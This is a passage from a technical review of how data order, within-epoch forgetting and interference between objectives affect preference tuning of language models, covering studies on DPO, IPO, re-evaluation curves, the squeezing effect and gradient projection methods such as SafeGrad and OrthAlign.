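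However, sharing weights isn't enough to make order matter. Suppose a model has one weight, w, which adds w to the log-odds on prompt A and 2w to those on prompt B. Source 1 contains only prompt A, and its loss is lowest when the log-odds are 1.0 above the reference, so it raises w by 1.0. Source 2 contains only prompt B, and its loss is lowest when the log-odds are 0.4 below the reference, so it lowers w by 0.2. With a moving reference, w rises by 0.8 in either order. The log-odds on prompt B therefore rise by 1.6, although training on source 2 alone would lower them by 0.4. With a fixed reference, w changes by −0.2 or +1.0, depending on which source comes last.

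Order does not matter in the moving-reference case because the log-odds are a linear function of the weight, so a given change in w has the same effect wherever it starts. In a neural network, the effect of changing one weight depends on the others, so order can matter again. This is one source of the Lie bracket, and of the order-specific component that Sweeney found in the weights after two swapped updates. Resetting the reference removes another source of order dependence, because every pair begins the new stage with a margin of zero, whatever the previous stage did to that pair.

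The theorem also assumes that the data are fixed in advance, but some developers have the current model write the responses that raters compare in the next round. Chen and colleagues show that the IPO optimum generally depends on which responses are sampled, so the effect of a later data source could depend on what the model learned earlier.

### Single pairs within an epoch

The theorem applies to the order of whole sources, not to the shuffle inside an epoch. In an ordinary DPO run, the reference stays fixed and each batch contributes one small step instead of a full optimisation. A later pair doesn't completely overwrite an earlier one, which is what happens in the fixed-reference example, but their effects don't simply add up either.

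Exact training on a shuffled mixture would be independent of order for another reason. If the mixture's loss has a single finite minimum, training would eventually reach it in any order, as long as the learning rate fell at a suitable pace. With equal numbers of comparisons from the two sources in the example, y would win 50.7% of them, and the log-odds would end at 0.30. That is half the result of training in stages, because mixing roughly averages the sources' effects instead of adding them. A run of a few hundred updates can stop far from this minimum, and the theorem does not limit how much the order of its pairs could matter.

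### Testing source order in real models

Tamine and colleagues tested how well order-independence holds in practice on four instruction-tuned models: SmolLM (135 million parameters), Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion), Llama 3.2 (1 billion) and Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion). They divided UltraFeedback into nine subsets by prompt source and paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one.

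The researchers trained each model on sets of three, six and nine sources, using three orders for each set, one of them the reverse of another. They trained on each source with IPO for up to three epochs and kept the checkpoint that did best on held-out pairs from that source. That checkpoint was the starting point and reference model for the next source.

To compare two finished models, they calculated each model's log-odds of the chosen over the rejected response on 512 held-out pairs and averaged the absolute differences between the models. To measure how much models would differ even with the same data order, they trained on one of the orders three times with different seeds and averaged the differences between those runs.

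In all 36 comparisons between orders, the difference was at most twice this retraining variability. Adding up the changes from models trained on single sources also predicted the log-odds of the sequentially trained models to within the same limit. In DPO runs on the two smallest models, the differences between orders were similarly small, about as large as retraining variability.

The theorem can't explain the small order effect in the DPO result, because each prompt had one uncontradicted pair and the loss therefore had no finite minimum. A plausible explanation is that each stage changed the model only slightly, so its log-odds responded almost linearly to the changes in weights.

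These results allow for a substantial order effect, because the limit was twice the retraining noise. Describing order effects as "no larger than retraining noise" would therefore overstate the results. If source order and the seed contribute independently, doubling the typical difference quadruples its variance, and source order would account for three-quarters of the total. Its share could be higher, because the runs in different orders used the same seed and may have shared some random variation.

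The noise was sizeable. In a related experiment with SmolLM, repeated runs of the same procedure differed on average by as much as 0.60 in log-odds with three sources and 0.90 with nine. Doubling those values gives 1.2 and 1.8, which would multiply the odds between two responses by about 3 and 6. Such a shift wouldn't necessarily change which response the model favours, because the log-odds for a complete response add up over many tokens. An average over 512 pairs could also hide large changes on a few of them.

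Retraining noise may also consist partly of order effects. A new seed normally reshuffles the examples within each source, and it changes almost nothing else if dropout is off and there are no new adapters to initialise. In that case, the experiment would show only that rearranging whole sources changes the model at most about twice as much as reshuffling the examples within them. Repeated runs with the shuffle held fixed would be needed to tell whether both effects are small or both are large, and using more than three seeds would improve the noise estimate.

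The choice of sources also limits the result. All nine came from a dataset about general response quality, and none were chosen because their preferences conflict. On helpfulness and harmlessness data, Bhandari and colleagues found different final margins in the two orders even though they reset the reference, but they used only one seed.

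## Forgetting within a single pass over the data

If later updates undo some of what the model learned from earlier ones, the finished model will retain late examples better, and shuffling the data differently will change which examples it retains best. This could explain part of the retraining noise that Tamine and colleagues measured.

Within-epoch forgetting is the loss, by the end of a pass, of what the model learned from examples earlier in that pass. General improvement during training can hide this loss. Suppose that just after an update, a pair in the batch has a reward margin of 0.12, while held-out pairs from the same dataset average 0.05, giving the trained pair an advantage of 0.07. By the end of the pass, its margin is 0.32 and the held-out average is 0.30, so its advantage has fallen to 0.02. Although the margin has grown, the model has lost 0.05 of the 0.07 it learned from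 this pair in particular. An exact measure of forgetting is therefore an example's advantage over comparable unseen examples just after its update, minus its advantage at the end of the pass.

Within-epoch forgetting can occur even when every batch is a random sample of the same data, unlike catastrophic forgetting, which involves a change of task. Older work counts "forgetting events", a term that Toneva and colleagues introduced in 2018 for cases where an image classifier labels a training example correctly and later labels it wrongly. Some examples had no such event over many epochs. In a single DPO pass, counting these events would miss a preference that weakened without reversing.

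### The re-evaluation curve

The most detailed evidence on position comes from pre-training. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, studied nearly 600 runs of models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters. After each run they froze the final weights θ_T and computed the loss on every training batch again, in the original order. The re-evaluation curve plots this loss against the step t at which training used the batch:

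L_re(t) = L(B_t; θ_T).

The loss on early batches was about the same as on text the model had never seen, and it dipped for batches from later in the run. The batches were random samples from one distribution, so early ones were no harder on average than late ones. If the model had retained them all equally, the loss would have been level across batches. Early updates are made when the weights are far from their final values, and they lose their effect as the weights continue to change.

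To test whether the valley is a good place for important data, Bergsma and colleagues trained 610-million-parameter models on 50 billion tokens, including 5 billion from a code-rich mixture. For each of three learning rate schedules, they trained ten models, each with the code mixture in a different tenth of the run, and measured the loss on held-out code. The best position was always the tenth where the re-evaluation curve was lowest. In one schedule, the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of the steps, and the best position came before the drop, even though the ordinary training loss kept falling after it. But in each schedule, only the best of the ten positions beat mixing the code evenly through the run.

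When the learning rate declined linearly to zero, placing the data in the last tenth of the run worked best, although the curve turned upwards in the final steps. A tenth of the run is too coarse a unit to test those steps separately, so a further experiment used a smaller one. The researchers trained a pre-trained 3.9-billion-parameter model for another 3,303 steps, again with a linear decline to zero. They inserted 234 steps of mathematics-heavy data either from step 1,980 or at the end. The earlier position gave a slightly lower loss on held-out mathematics at all three learning rates tested. In the original pre-training run, the predicted best position was about 97% of the way through, and inserting the data there worked as well as the best of the continued runs.

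High loss has different causes at the two ends of the curve. The model learned something from the early batches and later forgot it. It learned very little from the last batches because the learning rate was near zero, so their high loss is not forgetting. Bergsma and colleagues use this second cause to explain why finishing on maths training problems helped the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model but not the 405-billion one. They calculate that the larger model's final phase lasted only about three updates, with the learning rate falling from 0.0000008 to zero.

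### How much weight decay erases

AdamW offers one possible mechanism for the forgetting. With learning rate η_t and weight decay λ, each step is

θ_t = (1 − η_t λ) θ_(t−1) − η_t u_t,

where u_t is the gradient after AdamW has averaged and rescaled it. The factor (1 − η_t λ) shrinks everything already in the weights, including earlier updates. Applying the rule repeatedly shows that the final weights are a weighted average of the terms −u_i/λ and the starting weights. The coefficient of update i is

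c_i = η_i λ × (1 − η_(i+1) λ) × … × (1 − η_T λ).

An update has a large coefficient if its learning rate was high and little shrinkage followed. With a constant learning rate, the average covers roughly the last 1/(ηλ) steps. If that window is a tenth of the run, an update from the halfway point keeps only e^(−5), or about 0.7%, of its size by the end.

Bergsma and colleagues found that runs with the same schedule and the same ratio of 1/(ηλ) to run length had curves of nearly the same shape, whether the researchers varied the learning rate, the weight decay or the batch size. Changing AdamW's two averaging constants hardly altered the shape, even without momentum, so the uneven weights that momentum gives to positions in a short window seem to matter little over a whole pre-training run.

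The coefficients alone didn't predict the curve, however. In a run whose learning rate rose and fell in cycles, the early peaks in c_i left almost no dip in the loss, while the late ones left deep dips. The researchers therefore added a factor for position:

predicted loss = 1 − c(t)^p × t^m.

Here t is the fraction of training completed, c(t) is the coefficient rescaled to a maximum of 1, and a predicted loss of 1 means no retention. They fixed p at 0.5 and fitted m, which sets how late in the run the curve starts to follow the coefficients. They then fitted a rule for m on the smallest models, and the resulting predictions correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with the real curves at every model size. They explain the extra factor by suggesting that an update computed far from the final weights may no longer help its own batch, even if the update has survived.

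Fine-tuning is very different. In a run of 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.00001 and weight decay of 0.01, each step shrinks the weights by one part in ten million. Even if the learning rate never falls, the first update keeps (1 − 0.0000001)^999, or 99.99%, of its size. The averaging window, 1/(ηλ), is ten million steps, 10,000 times the length of the run. With Hugging Face's default weight decay of zero, earlier updates don't shrink at all, so the coefficients follow the learning rate schedule, as the table shows for a linear decline to zero without warm-up.

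| Step | Learning rate, share of peak | Update left after weight decay | Predicted loss, m = 0 | Predicted loss, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 99.996% | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 99.999% | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 667 | 0.33 | over 99.999% | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| 900 | 0.10 | over 99.999% | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 990 | 0.01 | over 99.999% | 0.90 | 0.90 |

For this schedule, predicted loss is lowest at the fraction m/(m + p) of the run. With p at 0.5, this minimum is at the start for m = 0, two-thirds of the way through for m = 1, and 90% of the way through for m = 4.5. Which examples the model retains best therefore depends almost entirely on m.

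Bergsma and colleagues count t from the beginning of pre-training, so in a short run from a trained checkpoint t^m stays close to 1 throughout, as in the column for m = 0. That approach described their continued pre-training well. For this fine-tuning case, it predicts that the earliest examples leave the strongest trace, because they get the largest steps. But the fitted runs had averaging windows no longer than the run itself, and the researchers left fine-tuning to later work. With t^m near 1, the formula also cannot represent one update undoing another, which is the only kind of forgetting possible in such a run.

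### Forgetting caused by later updates

An update can remain in the weights at full size while later updates cancel its effect on the model's output. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of this forgetting depends on weight decay. They inserted benchmark questions into the training data of a 124-million-parameter model, then continued training on other text with four different weight decay settings. More weight decay made the model forget faster, but at every setting its advantage on the inserted questions disappeared faster than weight decay alone would have removed the updates. The model also forgot without any weight decay.

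In another experiment, Bordt and colleagues trained a model of the same size on the questions between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into pre-training. After another 2.5 billion tokens, it still did better on them than on held-out questions, but after 12.5 billion tokens the advantage was gone, even for questions that had appeared 144 times. They also trained OLMo-7B on four benchmarks from an intermediate checkpoint, using each question four times. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average, and 25,000 further updates removed 87% of the gain. That is about 89 times as many updates as one epoch of 9,000 preference pairs in batches of 32. A one-billion-parameter OLMo model forgot at the same rate once the researchers scaled the number of tokens by model size, which suggests that larger models forget more slowly.

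In *Octen-WebGR*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found forgetting during fine-tuning. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer web searches from memory by producing a two-token code for one of 201 million pages. Each example paired a search query with a page that users had clicked. They used AdamW without weight decay and put the examples in random order, so the forgetting had to come from later updates. They measured later training by adding up the learning rates of all the steps after an example, a total they call Λ.

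In the first training round on the full set of pages, the model kept a pair's correct page in its top ten when Λ, the sum of the learning rates over the steps after that pair, was no more than about 0.29. It had forgotten about half of the pairs at 0.42 and essentially all of them above 0.56. At the peak learning rate of 0.0001, these values correspond to 2,900, 4,200 and 5,600 steps. The number of steps alone predicted forgetting poorly. In a later round, some pairs were followed by 5,900 steps, but the learning rate was falling, so Λ was only about 0.30, and the model retained these pairs as well as those it saw later.

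Limited capacity could have produced a similar pattern, since a model that stores more pairs might have less room for each. To test this, Xu and colleagues compared runs on 8 million and 32 million pages, matching pairs by the amount of training that followed them. Across five model sizes, models trained on more pages retained the first token of the code no worse. Batch size also made little difference to the rate of forgetting at a given Λ. The smallest model kept between 67% and 72% of its gain on the first token from Λ = 0.035 to Λ = 0.21, whether the batch was half or four times the normal size.

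### Whether the last examples have an advantage

If later updates cause forgetting, a model should best remember the examples it saw last. *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training a 636-million-parameter model for one epoch on Wikipedia articles divided into eight batches. The researchers placed each batch in each of the eight positions, shuffled the other batches several times, and averaged the finished model's perplexity on the placed batch. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better. The model tended to forget earlier batches more than later ones.

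Eight batches have 40,320 possible orders, too many to train. The researchers' method, called FUT, trains once in a reference order and saves the weights θ_t before each update. For every combination of saved weights and batch, it computes Adam's update and how that update changes with the weights. It can then estimate the weights γ_t under a new order, one step at a time:

γ_(t+1) ≈ γ_t − η × [ update at θ_t + (γ_t − θ_t) × derivative of the update at θ_t ].

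This method uses 64 combinations of weights and batch instead of a full run for every order. With eight batches, its average error in estimating perplexity was 0.0165, barely better than the 0.0205 from guessing at random within the observed range. Adding second derivatives reduced the error to 0.0085. The conclusion about position doesn't depend on these estimates, because Yang and colleagues also retrained the model in different orders and found the same pattern. The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because the reported perplexities are around 1.4, far below what language models normally reach on Wikipedia text, and eight updates are far fewer than in an ordinary run.

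The benefit of coming late depends on the learning rate. Xu and colleagues compared two versions of their last training round, which used the same examples in the same order but different learning-rate schedules. They looked at pairs that occurred once, early in the main version's learning-rate decay. The training after these pairs added up to nearly the same total in both versions (Λ of 0.45 and 0.44), but one version processed them at 79% of the peak learning rate and the other at 35%. Accuracy on them rose by 6.2 points at the higher rate and 0.3 at the lower. Pairs that came when the learning rate was at or below 20% of its peak gained almost nothing. The team recommends placing important examples late, but while the learning rate is still at least a quarter of its peak. In the 1,000-step example above, that limit would come at step 750.

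Their random ordering also allowed a direct comparison of examples inside the final stretch of decay with those before it. In the third round, this stretch covered 27.5% of the examples, and the model ranked the correct page first for 45.3% of the pairs inside it and 30.0% of those before it. The gap shrank to 1.8 points, within the noise, when the sample gave more weight to popular searches. In the fourth round, where the decay covered 74% of the examples, there was no gap. Position clearly mattered for some data and schedules, but the model did not always retain later examples better.

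The choice of measure matters too. Bergsma and colleagues cite a 2023 study of Pythia, a family of open language models. The study found that the passages these models could reproduce word for word came about equally from all parts of training. Bergsma and colleagues suggest that exact reproduction is too coarse a measure to detect smaller differences in loss.

### Repeated examples and repeated orders

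Many examples occur more than once because training lasts several epochs or the data contain near-duplicates. In Bordt and colleagues' pre-training runs, the model retained questions best when their repetitions were spread evenly through training, better even than when they clustered near the end. When the researchers followed the benchmark questions with the same 100 million tokens repeated, rather than new data, the model's advantage on those questions levelled off above zero instead of disappearing. This may explain why some earlier studies, which trained for many epochs on one dataset, found that forgetting stopped at a stable level.

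When a model is fine-tuned on documents repeatedly in the same order, it can begin to recover a forgotten document before seeing it again. Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Reawakening knowledge*, fine-tuned the one-billion-parameter Pythia model on 100 news articles, taking ten gradient steps on each before moving to the next. They repeated the sequence five times in the same order. In the first epoch, the loss on article 1 dropped during its own ten steps and then rose as training moved through the other articles. In the second epoch, it again rose at first but peaked around article 60. By the time article 1 came up again, the model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten during that epoch. They call this anticipatory recovery. When they reshuffled the other 99 articles each epoch, the loss on article 1 kept rising until its next turn.

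The articles were selected at random, and no input contained more than one of them. The best explanation seems to be that repeated training makes the model's internal representations of neighbouring articles more alike, so an update on one also lowers the loss on the other. Training on article 20 lowers the loss on article 21 about as much as training on article 21 lowers the loss on article 20. When plotted along their main directions of change, the weights followed a spiral with one turn per epoch, which brought the model back towards its earlier state just before each article returned.

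Larger models recovered more, and recovery rose sharply between 160 million and 410 million parameters. Recovery was also stronger with more steps per article. With a single step, it was slight and required a higher learning rate. A normal preference-tuning run should show little of this effect because it takes one step per batch and reshuffles between epochs, if it has more than one. But the experiment is a reason not to assume that forgetting always increases with the time since an example was seen. If software reuses the same shuffle in every epoch, an example's neighbours could matter as well as its position.

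### From these experiments to preference tuning

None of these experiments used preference pairs. The re-evaluation curves and the contamination results come from pre-training, and the eight-batch study trained a small model on ordinary text. The web-search and news-article experiments used fine-tuning, but to teach a model specific facts or passages. Their results would carry over to a short DPO run only if later updates moved the model far enough to undo earlier ones.

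The web-search model's results give reason to doubt that a short, gentle run would erase most of its early examples. In the 1,000-step example with a linear decline, the learning rates add up to only 0.005. The correct page began to drop out of the top ten at a total nearly 60 times higher. First place was easier to lose, but even there the four- and eight-billion-parameter models lost half of what a pair had added only after a total of 0.04 to 0.12. The comparison is rough because the same learning rate can change different models by different amounts, and LoRA runs often use much higher rates on far fewer weights. A pair's extra margin may also be so small that even a slight change removes it.

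Forgetting also depends on how many pairs teach the same thing. If thousands of pairs reward polite answers, later pairs reinforce what earlier ones taught, and losing the details of any one pair will hardly affect the model's politeness. A rule that appears in only five of 9,000 pairs is more at risk of being forgotten. In a random shuffle, all five fall in the first half of the epoch about 3% of the time, and none falls in the last quarter about 24% of the time. If position strongly affects retention, the model could retain such a rule under one seed and forget it under another while the average margin stays the same.

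Researchers can test for forgetting within a DPO run by computing the finished model's margin on every training pair, grouping the pairs by when training used them, and comparing each group with held-out pairs. This takes little compute. Because the shuffle assigns positions at random, any consistent difference between groups is an effect of position. A single run might not be enough to detect it. With 9,000 pairs, each tenth of the epoch contains 900. If about 67% of pairs have a positive margin, as in one of Bhandari and colleagues' measurements, chance alone could produce a gap of about 4 percentage points between the first tenth and the last. Averaging over ten shuffles would reduce that to about 1.4 points.

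## How learning one preference changes another

When weight decay is negligible, only later updates on other pairs can erase the effect of an early preference pair. Interference is the change that an update on one example causes in the model's behaviour on another. It can be harmful, as when training a model to refuse dangerous requests may make it less helpful, or beneficial, as when training it to follow instructions may also make it more honest.

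### One update seen from another prompt

A language model first gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use this structure to calculate how a gradient step on prompt u changes the log-probabilities of all tokens after another prompt o:

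change in log p(· | o) = −η × A(o) × K(o, u) × G(u) + terms of order η².

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, gives the three factors plain names, explained here from right to left:

- The prediction gap, G(u), is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. In SFT it equals the model's current probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the target token and 0 for every other token, so it shrinks as the model learns the example.
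- The similarity, K(o, u), multiplies the gradients of the logits at the two prompts. It is large when the same weights control both predictions. Researchers call it the empirical neural tangent kernel.
- The normalisation, A(o), subtracts the average change in the logits, weighted by the current probabilities, because the new probabilities must still add up to one.

Suppose a model begins every answer with either "Sorry" or "Sure". On a dangerous request, "Sorry" has a probability of 40%, and an SFT step trains the model to say it. The prediction gap is −0.6 for "Sorry" and +0.6 for "Sure". Suppose also that the learning rate times the similarity is 1 for the dangerous request and 0.5 for a harmless request with similar wording. The step raises the probability of "Sorry" from 40% to 69% on the dangerous request. On the harmless one, it changes the logit of "Sorry" by +0.3 and that of "Sure"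 by −0.3, which raises the probability of "Sorry" from 10% to 17%. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the formula to over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, and covers only the first token of the answer to keep the calculation manageable.

For whole responses, the formula sums over tokens, and the similarity depends on the responses as well as the prompts. For DPO, the formula has one part for the chosen response and another, with the opposite sign, for the rejected one. Both parts are multiplied by β and by σ(−m), which shrinks as the reward margin m grows, so a pair with a large margin interferes less with other pairs.

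Order matters only if one update changes the three factors for the next. If the factors barely change, the finished model will be nearly the same in either order, even when the two preferences interfere strongly.

Ren and Sutherland's analysis assumes that the relative similarity between examples stays fairly stable during training, an assumption they checked on handwritten digits and language models. In their SFT runs, the chosen answer to one training question also became more likely as an answer to a different question. They suggest that this causes some hallucinations.

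### The squeezing effect

DPO pushes down the probability of rejected responses, which can have a side effect that SFT doesn't have. Under softmax, pushing down one token's probability raises every other token's logit in proportion to its own current probability, so the most likely of those tokens gains the most. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

The table shows a push of equal strength on two tokens in a four-token vocabulary, first the least likely and then the most likely.

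| Token | Before | After a push on D | After a push on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 89.0% | 74.3% |
| B | 15% | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| C | 4% | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Pushing down D lowers its probability by less than one percentage point but raises A's by nine, and nearly all of that gain comes from B and C. Pushing down A instead raises the probability of all the other tokens. Squeezing is therefore worst when the rejected response was already unlikely, as often happens when another model or a person wrote it. *SPS* (2026) describes the same concentration of probability in reinforcement learning, where training also pushes down responses with low rewards.

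DPO's upward push on the chosen response partly offsets this squeezing. Where the two responses share all their earlier tokens, the formula's two parts cancel except on the chosen and rejected tokens, so no squeezing occurs. Once the responses diverge, the model predicts their tokens in different contexts, so the cancellation is incomplete.

Ren and Sutherland tested the prediction on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, with 5,000 examples from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. Over eight epochs of DPO, the chosen response, the rejected response and all the rephrasings they tracked became less likely. The probability moved to the model's most likely token at each position of the chosen response. The total log-probability of those tokens rose from −113 to −63. Most DPO runs are much shorter than eight epochs, so a single pass should show a weaker effect.

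They also found that earlier training can reduce the effect. When the SFT stage included the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones, the rejected responses were more likely at the start of DPO, and other responses lost probability more slowly. With ChatGPT as the judge, this model won 47% of comparisons with the model with ordinary SFT before DPO and 69% after four epochs of DPO. With Claude as the judge, it won 47% and 60%.

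*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes spillover between responses with related meanings as another possible reason for a fall in the chosen response's probability. When it tested one pair at a time, a single training step raised the probability of the chosen response, lowered that of the rejected one and hardly affected unrelated responses.

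When preference training makes the chosen response less likely, which responses gain probability matters more for safety than the drop itself. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), citing work by Razin and colleagues, notes that the shift is catastrophic only when it favors responses with the opposite meaning, such as carrying out a request instead of refusing it. Its own experiments added an SFT term to DPO to keep the chosen response likely. The chosen response's reward stayed between −0.072 and +0.052 while the rejected response's fell to −14.2, so almost all of the margin came from making the rejected response less likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) instead reduces the downward pressure on a rejected response once it is very unlikely, since suppressing it further teaches the model little about the preference.

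### Two preferences in both orders

Bhandari and colleagues measured interference between whole preferences by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two objectives in turn, in both orders, on four datasets. They chose the pairs of objectives to conflict to different degrees:

- HH-RLHF: helpfulness and harmlessness. The two sets share less than 1% of their prompts, and no pair has opposite labels in the two sets.
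- HelpSteer2: verbosity and coherence. Each pair contains two answers to one prompt whose ratings for the attribute differ by at least one point.
- PKU-SafeRLHF: helpfulness and harmlessness again, but many harmlessness pairs contrast a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer, which gives a much stronger training signal.
- UltraFeedback: instruction-following and honesty, which reward many of the same qualities.

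Every stage trained LoRA adapters for one epoch with β at 0.3. The stages took 58 to 69 updates on HelpSteer2, about 281 on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, and 875 on UltraFeedback.

The table shows mean reward margins on held-out pairs, always measured against the original model. The sum adds the effects of training the original model on each objective separately.

| Objective | This one only | Other one only | Sum | Both, this one first | Both, this one last |
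|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF harmlessness | 0.925 | −0.362 | 0.563 | 0.707 | 0.609 |
| HH-RLHF helpfulness | 0.731 | −0.508 | 0.223 | 0.228 | 0.283 |
| HelpSteer2 verbosity | 4.048 | −0.363 | 3.685 | 3.776 | 3.780 |
| HelpSteer2 coherence | 0.925 | −0.005 | 0.920 | 0.720 | 1.023 |
| PKU harmlessness | 14.071 | 1.318 | 15.389 | 16.930 | 13.184 |
| PKU helpfulness | 0.622 | 0.761 | 1.383 | 1.230 | 1.575 |
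| UltraFeedback instructions | 8.195 | 6.152 | 14.347 | 15.114 | 15.745 |
| UltraFeedback honesty | 5.331 | 7.471 | 12.802 | 13.114 | 13.572 |

On HH-RLHF, later helpfulness training cut the harmlessness margin by 23.6%, from 0.925 to 0.707. Later harmlessness training cut the helpfulness margin by 68.8%, from 0.731 to 0.228. The share of pairs with a positive margin fell from 67.0% to 61.4% for harmlessness and from 66.1% to 55.4% for helpfulness. Both shares stayed above the neutral 50%, so the model had lost only part of each preference.

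The finished models are fairly similar, even though those percentages suggest that order matters a great deal. Training on harmlessness first ended with helpfulness at 0.283 and harmlessness at 0.707, compared with 0.228 and 0.609 when helpfulness came first. Harmlessness training lowered the helpfulness margin by 0.508 when it started from the original model and by 0.503 when it followed helpfulness training. Most of the 68.8% loss is therefore an effect of harmlessness training that occurs in either order.

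The same holds fairly well across the other datasets. The value in the sum column is within 28% of the final margin in all 16 cases. This is consistent with the approximate additivity that Tamine and colleagues found when each stage resets the reference model.

Training on one preference sometimes improved another. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the harmlessness margin rose from 14.071 to 16.930 after helpfulness training, and the share of positive pairs stayed at about 96%. On UltraFeedback, instruction-following and honesty both improved in both training orders. Training on instruction-following alone raised the honesty margin more than training on honesty did.

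Six of the eight objectives had a higher margin when they came last. The exceptions were harmlessness on HH-RLHF and on PKU-SafeRLHF. Coherence had the largest relative gap, with a margin of 0.720 when it came first and 1.023 when it came last. But the study used a single seed, so the gaps between the two orders may be no larger than those between two shuffles of the same data.

Bhandari and colleagues also divided the held-out pairs for the first objective into quarters by their margin after the first stage, calculated from per-token log-probabilities instead of the reward margin. When harmlessness followed helpfulness on HH-RLHF, the quarter with the lowest margins lost nothing on average, and the quarter with the highest lost 0.093. On UltraFeedback, the highest quarter gained most, by 0.805 for instruction-following and 1.027 for honesty, compared with 0.106 and 0.019 for the lowest.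 In most of the eight runs, the second stage seems to have widened or narrowed the existing differences between pairs.

Individual pairs often moved in the opposite direction from the average. After coherence training on HelpSteer2, the mean reward margin for verbosity fell by 6.7%, yet the per-token margin rose on 60.9% of verbosity pairs. On HH-RLHF, harmlessness training greatly lowered the average for helpfulness pairs, but 39.3% of them improved.

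### Whether the gradients oppose each other

When training on one preference makes a model worse at another, the usual explanation is that the gradients of the two objectives point in opposing directions. To leading order, an SGD step on objective B changes the loss on objective A by −η g_A · g_B, so A gets worse when the product is negative. Researchers usually report the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is −1 for opposite directions, 0 for a right angle and +1 for the same direction.

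Bhandari and colleagues measured this cosine five to eight times in each run, using the adapters' weights and a fixed batch from the first objective. The averages ranged from −0.007 to +0.028. The second stage changed the adapters' weights by 4.5% to 16.1% of their length after the first stage, and the change was almost exactly perpendicular to those weights. They conclude that direct opposition is probably not the main cause and suggest drift or a difference in signal strength instead, though they call this evidence suggestive.

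A cosine near zero between the gradients of two objectives is weaker evidence against conflict than it appears, because batch gradients are noisy. If only 1% of a gradient's squared length is common to all batches of its objective, two completely opposed objectives would have a cosine of about −0.01. The cosine should therefore be compared with the cosine between two batches from the same objective. If that were also around 0.01, a cosine of −0.007 between objectives would mean severe conflict.

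The signs of the average cosines weakly support direct interference. Seven of the eight averages differed from zero, and in five of those the sign matched the direction in which the first objective's margin moved. Both HH-RLHF values were negative, and the largest positive value came from the PKU-SafeRLHF run in which harmlessness training raised the helpfulness margin. With so few measurements per run, this pattern could be due to chance. The values 0.508 and 0.503 are also nearly equal, which favours a direct effect, because damage that arose only near the optimum of a learned preference should have been smaller in a model that had never learned it.

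A measurement of the whole model can also miss conflict in some of its parts. In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) scored attention heads, the components that let a model combine information from different tokens. A head scored higher the more its safety gradient opposed its gradient on general questions, and the more general performance depended on that head. They trained three models for safety, updating either the highest-scoring quarter of heads or the lowest-scoring quarter. On Llama, general capability fell from 66.1 to 56.0 with the high-scoring heads and to 61.3 with the low-scoring ones, for almost the same safety score. On Qwen, it fell from 76.9 to 54.8 with the high-scoring heads and to 73.3 with the low-scoring ones. This is good evidence that the location of an update matters. But because the score combines conflict with importance, the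 experiment doesn't show that opposed gradients alone caused the damage.

### Removing the conflict by projection

If opposed gradients cause the damage, removing the opposing part should prevent it. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, apply this idea to supervised fine-tuning on user data that may contain harmful examples. At each step they compute the gradient on the user's data and the gradient on a small safety set. When the two conflict, they replace the user gradient with

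g_user − (g_user · g_safe / |g_safe|²) × g_safe.

If the safety gradient is (1, 0) and the user gradient is (−1, 2), the projection changes the user gradient to (0, 2). The method then adds the safety gradient to the update. *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2026) traces such projections to GEM, a 2017 method, and notes that they often double or triple the cost of training.

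The two gradients conflicted more when more of the user's data was harmful. Their cosine was 0.02 for a clean dataset, −0.05 when a quarter of the examples were harmful and −0.16 when all of them were. After ordinary fine-tuning on data that was a quarter harmful, a four-billion-parameter Gemma model gave unsafe answers to 53.8% of test prompts. Mixing in 100 safety examples reduced this to 37.5%, and SafeGrad reduced it to 4.2% with almost no loss of accuracy on the user's task.

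Yi and colleagues' gradient cosines are good evidence that explicitly harmful data oppose safety training. They don't explain the damage from clean data, where the gradients showed no conflict. SafeGrad's success is also hard to attribute to projection alone, because the method trains on safety examples at every step and uses a loss that keeps the model's full output distribution close to the original model's.

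Yi and colleagues used AdamW, which rescales each weight's step separately, so a gradient at right angles to the safety gradient may not produce an update at right angles to it. For example, if the safety gradient is (1, 1), the projected gradient is (1, −1), and AdamW shrinks the second weight's step tenfold, the update direction becomes (1, −0.1), which is no longer at right angles to the safety gradient.

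*OrthAlign* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a different projection. After training on one preference, it decomposes the weights into directions ranked by influence, then confines training on the next preference to directions that hardly affected the first. To decide how many directions to allow, it strengthens the weakest ones and checks how far the first preference's reward falls.

In a test on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained first for harmlessness and then for helpfulness, projection raised DPO's harmless rate from 71.2% to 93.8% and its helpfulness win rate from 60.2% to 65.7%. Restricting the updates shouldn't by itself improve helpfulness, so projection may have had some other benefit, such as limiting overfitting. In a further test, increasing the number of directions open to helpfulness training from 12 to 26 lowered the harmless rate from 93.8% to 81.3%, while helpfulness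 changed little beyond 14 directions. This supports the idea that damage comes from movement in particular directions.

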